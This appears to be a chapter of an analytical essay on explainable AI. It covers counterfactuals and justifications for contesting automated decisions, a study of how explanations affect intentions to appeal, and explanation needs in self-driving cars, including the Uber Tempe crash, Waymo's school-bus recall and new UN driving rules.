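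### Counterfactuals as grounds for a challenge

Huang and Grote (2026), in *Counterfactual Explanations and the Scope of Contestability*, are more hopeful about counterfactuals, partly because they require only that counterfactuals provide enough information to trigger a review of a decision, not enough to overturn it. They also consider discrimination, which Freiesleben and colleagues deliberately leave aside.

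Suppose a company's program rejects a job applicant called Kenji, who would have got an interview if he had been white. This counterfactual shows that his own rejection, not merely that of someone similar, depended on his race, which should have played no part in it. He needn't prove that he was the best candidate, and it doesn't matter if another year of experience would also have got him the interview.

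Such clear cases are probably rare. Huang and Grote discuss Kyle Behm, who had bipolar disorder and whose applications for low-skilled service jobs failed because of a personality test. He could start an argument from the counterfactual that a better test result would have got him an interview, but he would still have to show that his illness had lowered his result and that it was irrelevant to the work.

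The main problem is that many counterfactuals are true at once, and the company chooses which one to provide. It could tell Kenji about the extra year of experience and never mention race. One counterfactual will seldom both help people succeed next time and show discrimination, because useful advice concerns things they can change and evidence of discrimination usually concerns things they can't. Checking every combination of protected characteristics is also laborious. A program might reject a black woman and still reject her if only her race or only her sex were different, but accept her if she were a white man. With n protected characteristics, even if each has just one alternative, there are 2ⁿ − 1 combinations to test, which is 3 for two characteristics and 1,023 for ten.

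Counterfactuals are also an inefficient way to find errors in data. In another of Huang and Grote's examples, a bank refuses Aisha a mortgage because its records overstate her debt-to-income ratio. She would discover the error if the bank told her that a lower ratio would have been enough and she knew that hers was already lower. The bank could instead show her the record. Their example of Yaojun, a vegan whom a model classifies as at risk of chronic fatigue, shows how much knowledge a challenge can require. The classification presumably reflects the fact that vegans often get too little iron, but Yaojun has thalassaemia, a blood disorder that tends to cause an excess of iron. The counterfactual that he would not be at risk if he ate meat helps him only if he knows all this.

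Their solution is to let people ask the model a limited number of their own questions, with help from a case worker who knows the law and the system. The limit is necessary because enough answers would reveal the model or other people's data. In the lender's case, eight questions would reveal everything. If Ben could ask only three and changed one answer each time, he would get three refusals and learn little about how to succeed. An experienced case worker would suggest trying a job and savings together.

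This seems the most promising use of counterfactuals in a dispute, because it takes the choice away from the company. Explanation cards would not do that, since the lender writes them. But case workers are expensive, and Huang and Grote leave open how much it is reasonable to spend on them. Few companies would voluntarily pay for a case worker over a phone contract at €10 a month.

### Explanation and justification

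The explanations discussed so far describe how a model reached its decision. Górski argues that a person challenging a decision also needs reasons why it was acceptable. He borrows a distinction from the philosophy of science between how someone arrives at a conclusion and what supports it. A judge may reach a verdict by intuition, but lawyers assess it by the reasons in the written judgment. Similarly, a list showing that an applicant's age contributed 40% to a refusal describes how the program reached that result, but doesn't establish whether a lender may hold age against people.

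Górski warns that technical explanations can formally satisfy the law without improving consumers' understanding. He therefore interprets the right to an explanation as covering a legal justification as well as a technical account. Kolarova and Schmude (2025) make a similar proposal in *Start Using Justifications When Explaining AI Systems to Decision Subjects*. They observe that people also want to know what a system is for and how an organisation uses it. They define justifications as descriptions of the norms and values that guide the system's use, and distinguish them from texts that merely rationalise a particular output.

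For Ana, the explanation is that she has no savings. A justification would add that people without savings are more likely to miss payments when something goes wrong, and that the law allows lenders to consider this. She could dispute either claim, for example by arguing that a steady job protects her just as well. With the explanation alone, she could dispute only whether she has savings.

Justification cannot replace explanation, though. Suppose a model refuses an applicant because of their contacts on a social network, but the lender writes that their savings were too low. Low savings would be a legitimate reason to refuse credit, but they had nothing to do with the decision. The Consumer Credit Directive requires lenders to assess people using relevant and accurate information about their income, expenses and other financial circumstances, so the applicant might have a strong case, but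 they could make it only if they knew what the model had used. Górski's broad interpretation avoids this problem because it requires both explanation and justification.

The Wisconsin justices mostly considered whether the sentence was justified, and concluded that the seriousness of the crime and Loomis's record supported it. Appeal courts have always reviewed human judges' decisions this way, because they cannot check whether the stated reasons were the real ones. But only the company's secrecy prevented anyone from checking how the risk score was produced.

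### Explanations and the wish to appeal

Explanations can also affect whether people want to challenge a decision. In November 2026, researchers at University College Dublin and Trinity College Dublin announced an experiment in which 859 adults in the UK imagined losing a court case that had been decided with the help of AI. One group received an explanation of how the AI worked, another received an explanation of how it had reached its recommendation in their case, and a third received none. ResponseSource's press release, *People trust unfavourable AI-assisted court decisions*, gives these results on scales from 1 to 7.

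| Explanation | Intention to appeal |
|---|---|
| None | 5.26 |
| How the AI works | 4.46 |
| How it reached this recommendation | 4.33 |

Trust also rose with an explanation. Participants' confidence that the process was reliable went from 2.82 to 4.22, and their emotional trust from 2.72 to 3.60. The researchers attribute this mainly to participants feeling fairly treated. The strongest factor was respect, which accounted for 61 to 72% of the link between explanations and trust. Marius Claudy, one of the researchers, said that an explanation signals that the court respects people's need to understand.

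Courts should treat people with respect whether or not it reduces appeals. But people can feel respected even when the explanation is false or the decision is wrong. The general explanation reduced the intention to appeal by 0.80 points and the specific one by 0.93, so most of the effect occurred even when people learned nothing about their own case. Someone who knows only how a system generally works can reasonably conclude that it is usually reliable, but can't tell whether it made a mistake in their case.

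Whether a drop in appeals is a good sign depends on who stops appealing. Suppose 100 people lose their cases, ten of them wrongly, and that without an explanation, half of those ten and half of the other 90 would appeal.

| Explanation | Appeals against the 90 correct decisions | Appeals against the 10 wrong decisions | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 45 | 5 | 50 |
| One that reassures everybody equally | 36 | 4 | 40 |
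| One that helps people recognise mistakes | 27 | 8 | 35 |

Both explanations reduce the number of appeals, and the more useful one reduces it further. But the reassuring one leaves one more wrong decision unchallenged, while the more useful one leads to three more appeals that deserve to succeed. A court that only counted appeals, or only asked people how much they trusted the process, would miss this difference. It would also have an incentive not to look for it, because appeals take time and money.

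The experiment doesn't show which row is closer to reality. ResponseSource's account mentions no comparison between correct and mistaken decisions, or between true and empty explanations. The participants also only imagined losing, and people who have really lost a case may have a lawyer who reads the explanation more critically. Even with an explanation, the average intention to appeal stayed slightly above the middle of the scale. A follow-up could give some participants a decision with a mistake that the explanation makes visible, such as a wrong date or somebody else's conviction, and count how many appeal.

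## Explanations of self-driving vehicles

When a self-driving car brakes hard, its passenger wants to know why within seconds, mainly to judge whether something is wrong, whereas someone who loses a court case has weeks to study the explanation and decide whether to appeal. If the car hits somebody, an investigator has to work out why that crash happened. A regulator has to decide whether such cars are safe enough to use public roads.

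The passenger and the investigator want local explanations because each asks about a single event, while the regulator wants a global one. But a crash can have causes that don't appear in any recording of it, so investigators often end up explaining much more than one event.

### The crash in Tempe

On the evening of 18 March 2018, a test car run by Uber killed a woman who was pushing a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. The car, a modified Volvo, was driving itself, with an operator in the driver's seat to take over in an emergency. The US National Transportation Safety Board's report, *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019), reconstructs the last seconds before the crash from the car's data.

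| Seconds before impact | How the system classified her | Where it expected her to go |
|---|---|---|
| 5.6 | vehicle | no prediction |
| 5.2 | unknown object | nowhere |
| 4.2 | vehicle | nowhere |
| 3.9 | vehicle | along the next lane |
| 3.8 to 2.7 | alternately vehicle and unknown object | alternately nowhere and along the next lane |
| 2.6 | bicycle | nowhere |
| 2.5 | bicycle | along the next lane |
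| 1.5 | unknown object, partly in the car's lane | nowhere; the system planned to steer around her |
| 1.2 | bicycle, fully in the car's path | along the car's lane; the system detected an emergency |

The woman was walking across the road the whole time, so the predictions look bizarre until one knows how Uber designed the system. Whenever the system reclassified an object, it discarded the record of where the object had been, so it couldn't tell how the object was moving. It treated unknown objects as stationary and generally expected vehicles and bicycles to travel along their lane. The goals it could assign to pedestrians did not include crossing the road away from a crosswalk.

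When the system detected the emergency, the car was going 43 mph (19.3 metres per second). The logged speeds put it about 22.3 metres from her, so stopping in time would have required a deceleration of roughly

v²/(2d) = 19.3²/(2 · 22.3) ≈ 8.4 m/s²

Police found that the car could decelerate at about 9 m/s² on that road, but Uber had limited the system to 7 m/s². The software therefore ruled out a stop that would have been barely possible if the brakes had taken full effect at once.

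Uber had also programmed the system to wait one second before braking in an emergency, because the company worried about false alarms. If the system still couldn't avoid a crash within its limits after that second, it would sound an alert and slow down gradually rather than brake hard to soften the impact. The alert came 0.2 seconds before impact, and the car hit the woman at 39 mph.

### What the log left out

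An investigator with only the log could have correctly explained that the system misclassified the woman and detected the danger too late, but not why the misclassification was so harmful. A system that kept her earlier positions might have predicted her path even without classifying her correctly. The NTSB learned about the discarded records and the one-second wait from the system's design.

Other findings came from Uber's practices, such as switching off the Volvo's own emergency braking during automated driving because the two systems' radars could interfere with each other. Volvo simulated 20 variations of the woman's movements and found that its system would have avoided her in 17 and hit her at less than 10 mph in the other three. The simulation assumed perfect sensors, but a British testing organisation recreated the crash on a closed course, where an ordinary Volvo of the same model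 either avoided the dummy or slowed considerably.

The operator's phone was streaming a television show, and she looked down for about five of the last six seconds. The NTSB named her failure to watch the road as the probable cause, and many people would probably have accepted that explanation alone. The NTSB also listed Uber's poor risk assessment and supervision as contributing causes. Uber had cut the number of operators per car from two to one a few months earlier and rarely checked the videos of operators. It also trained operators to expect people crossing outside crosswalks, so it knew about a danger that its software did not anticipate.

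Uber used these deeper explanations to decide what to change. It made the system keep an object's history after reclassification, removed the one-second wait and left Volvo's braking on. When Uber simulated the crash with later software, the system recognised the pedestrian 4.5 seconds before the original impact and braked in time. Uber ran this test itself, and because it had changed several things at once, the result doesn't show which change mattered most.

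### Explanations for the person in the car

The system warned the operator only a fifth of a second before the crash, too late for her to react. It had given her no signal during the four seconds when it kept changing its classification of the object ahead, or when it then began its one-second wait. The NTSB concluded that an attentive operator would probably have had time to avoid the crash or reduce its severity. But it also described her distraction as a typical effect of automation complacency, in which people stop paying attention to a system that usually works.

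Someone who may have to take over from a self-driving car needs explanations that improve their driving, and these may not be the ones they like best. In *Why did my car just do that?* (2015), Koo and colleagues tested this with 64 people in a driving simulator that sometimes braked automatically. Before it braked, some drivers heard what the car was about to do ("The car is braking"), some heard the reason ("Obstacle ahead"), and others heard both or neither. Those who heard only what the car was about to do drove poorly. Drivers preferred hearing only the reason, but they drove most safely after hearing both, which also gave them more negative feelings.

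The timing of an explanation affects trust as well as safety. *Look who's talking now* (Du et al., 2019) compared explanations given before and after a car acted, in a simulator experiment with 32 participants. Explanations given before the action were associated with more trust in the car and a stronger preference for it, but made no difference to anxiety or mental workload.

Wrong explanations can also change how people judge the driving. In *What Did My Car Say?* (2024), Kaufman and colleagues showed 232 people simulated drives with explanations that were sometimes wrong. The wrong explanations made participants less comfortable relying on the car and lowered their ratings of its driving ability, even though the driving was identical. If passengers judge the driving partly by the explanations, fluent explanations might also make poor driving look better.

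A robotaxi passenger usually can't take the wheel, so explanations during the ride can reasonably aim to reassure, provided they are true. The same explanations would be a poor choice for a test operator if they made her feel she could look away.

### Driving models that state their reasons

Some driving models produce explanations in words. In *Textual Explanations for Self-Driving Vehicles* (2018), Kim and colleagues trained one network to predict a car's acceleration and changes of course from video, and a second to describe what the car was doing and why. The second network learned from explanations by people who had watched recorded drives. They could only infer the driver's reasons, so the network learned to give explanations that an observer would find sensible.

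Kim and colleagues aligned the two networks' attention so that the explanation drew on the parts of the scene that had influenced the controls. They compared this with a version that explained the car's actions without that link. Alignment helps tie the explanation to the driving, but, like a medical heat map, it shows where a network attended and not what it responded to there. Both networks might attend to the same crossing, one because of a pedestrian and the other because of a painted line.

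More recent models can write the reason before planning a path. Nvidia's *Alpamayo-R1* (2025) describes a model trained on driving scenes labelled with the causes of each decision. Further training rewarded good reasoning and paths that matched it, and the match improved by 37%. But a match doesn't prove that the reasoning affected the path. The camera images could have led separately to the sentence "slow down for the cyclist" and to a path that slows down. A language model's written reasoning can likewise fit an answer without having produced it.

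A stricter test is to keep the images the same, replace the stated reason with "the road is clear", and see whether the planned path changes. If the path stays the same, the reason describes the driving without affecting it. A change would show that the reason affects how the car drives, which makes it a better explanation but also means that a wrong sentence could cause a crash.

### Robotaxis and school buses

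In 2025, robotaxis from Alphabet's company Waymo repeatedly drove past school buses that had stopped for children. The US National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA) opened an investigation in October. By late November, it knew of 19 incidents documented by the school district in Austin, Texas, according to *School Bus Follow Up Austin* (2025), an email by NHTSA official Tanya Topka.

NHTSA's *Information Request ID PE25013-1* (2025) shows what a regulator wants from an explanation. For each incident, NHTSA asked Waymo for a brief explanation of the car's decision and for video shown with the car's planned path and the movements it had predicted for other road users. If the video did not make the behaviour fully interpretable, Waymo had to add views of whatever else had influenced the decision. NHTSA also asked about the cars in general, including what caused the behaviour and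 how often each car had encountered a stopped school bus. The number of encounters is needed to judge whether 19 incidents make the failure rare or common.

Waymo gave its explanation in NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025). Its cars had a feature that kept them from blocking buses and other priority vehicles. In August 2025 Waymo released software with a new method of predicting other road users' behavior. As a result, a car that had correctly stopped for a school bus sometimes calculated that it was in the bus's way and drove on.

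This is a much better explanation than "the car failed to stop". Someone who checked the rule about blocking buses and the prediction method separately might find nothing wrong with either. The failure came from their combination, as with the job and savings in the loan model. The explanation also suggested a fix, which was to make staying put for a school bus take priority over getting out of its way. Waymo updated all 3,067 affected systems by 17 November.

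However, the incidents continued. The NTSB's *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026) gives preliminary findings about one in Austin on 12 January 2026. An empty Waymo car stopped for a bus and sent a remote worker the question "is this a school bus with active signals?" The worker, in Michigan, answered "No", and the car drove past while the bus's stop arms were still out. The software had correctly stopped the car, so an explanation has to include the worker's answer, and perhaps what the worker could see.

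Claims Journal's *US Opens Probe into Waymo Vehicles Over School Bus Safety Violations* (2026) reports that in November 2026 NHTSA began examining whether the remedy had been adequate, because most of the incidents had happened after Waymo said the remedy was complete. The later incidents show that an explanation can be specific, believable and useful to engineers without covering enough cases for a regulator to rely on it. They don't prove that Waymo's explanation of the earlier incidents was false, since the same behaviour can have several causes.

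A full explanation of why a car behaved as it did may also leave open whether it drove acceptably. In January 2026, a Waymo car in Santa Monica, California, hit a child who had run out from behind a double-parked car near a school. The child had minor injuries, according to NHTSA (2026), which is investigating whether the car was cautious enough. A log could show how quickly the car reacted once the child was visible. But investigators would also need a standard of caution to judge whether the car should already have been going more slowly, with other children and a crossing guard nearby.

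### Recorded data and safety cases

UN News' *New global rules clear the road for driverless vehicles* (2026) reports that a United Nations forum approved the first global regulations for fully automated driving in June 2026. CTV News' *First global rules adopted for self-driving cars* reports that countries adopted identical rules under two international agreements, and quotes an official who expects them to take effect in January 2027. Under the older agreement, a car made in one member country can be sold in the others without further checks. The United States and China belong only to the newer agreement. NHTSA's *Notice and Request for Comment* (2026) says that members of the newer agreement are expected to start putting the rules into national law but may decline if they give a reason. Xinhua's *China co-develops first global technical regulation for automated driving systems* (2026)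 reports that China is preparing mandatory standards with more detailed requirements.

The rules require cars to store safety-relevant data. GlobalAutoRegs' *ADS* (2026) summarises a draft amendment from May 2026 that specified images from 7 seconds before an event to 7 seconds after it. The working group later adopted a revised version. Seven seconds would have covered everything from the first detection of the woman in Tempe, though images alone would not have shown how the system classified her. *Automated driving moves closer to deployment as UN adopts global safety framework* (2026), from the car-part suppliers' association CLEPA, warns that excessive storage requirements could complicate vehicle design and cause bottlenecks. This is a fair concern about video, but a list of classifications and predicted paths takes up little space and was the most informative part of the Tempe data.

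The rules rely mainly on a safety case to answer the regulator's global question. Sidley's *A New Global Milestone for Autonomous Vehicles* (2026) describes a safety case as a structured, evidence-based argument that a vehicle is safe enough to sell. A company might claim that its cars stay stopped for school buses, cite tests in which they did, and argue that the tests cover the situations the cars will meet. A regulator can challenge each step. For example, tests of Waymo's software from July 2025 would have been poor evidence about the August release.

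A safety case has to explain why the whole arrangement is safe, including the company's management and any people who supervise the cars, where many of the causes in Tempe lay. It doesn't have to explain how a neural network recognises a bus. An inspector may accept a well-written argument that is wrong. The rules partly guard against this by requiring manufacturers to keep monitoring and reporting how their cars perform on the road. According to Global Issues' *New global rules clear the road for driverless vehicles* (2026), the cars must drive at least as well as a competent human.

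### Whether a good safety record is enough

If cars demonstrably meet that standard, explaining them may seem unnecessary. London makes a similar argument about medicine, that tested accuracy matters more than explanation. TechSpot's *Waymo robotaxis crashed 68% less often than human drivers* (2026) reports on an independent study of about 50 million miles, in which Waymo's cars had 1.28 crashes per million miles, compared with 4.06 for human drivers. For someone choosing between a robotaxi and a human-driven taxi, these figures are more useful than any explanation of how the car works.

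But a serious fault can be missing from the crash rate. The behaviour that led to Waymo's recall caused no collisions, so it did not affect the crash figures. Even a fault that does cause crashes can be hard to detect. Suppose a software update added one crash every ten million miles. The rate would rise from 1.28 to 1.38 per million, still 66% below the human rate. Over 50 million miles, the fault would add five crashes to an expected 64, and chance often produces a difference that large. Few people would find the average reassuring if the victims were mostly children near school buses.

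A safety record from old software is also weak evidence about new software. Waymo's cars began passing stopped buses in this way only after the August release, and the same doubt applies to every update. Statistics on specific behaviour are more sensitive to such faults than crash totals are. Waymo's engineers found this fault while analysing a rise in the number of times its cars passed school buses, but they then needed an explanation of the fault to correct it.

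When announcing the recall, Waymo's chief safety officer, Mauricio Peña, said in a statement to The Robot Report that Waymo had twelve times fewer injury crashes involving pedestrians than human drivers. But he added that high standards still meant recognising when its cars' behaviour "should be better".

Human drivers set a low standard for stopping for school buses. Of the six vehicles that passed the bus in Austin on 12 January, one was a Waymo car and five were driven by people. Finding out why one of those people failed to stop would not correct how the others drive. But when Waymo correctly identifies a fault in its software, it can remove the fault from thousands of cars within days. An explanation is therefore more useful for Waymo's cars than for a human driver, even if its cars are already safer.
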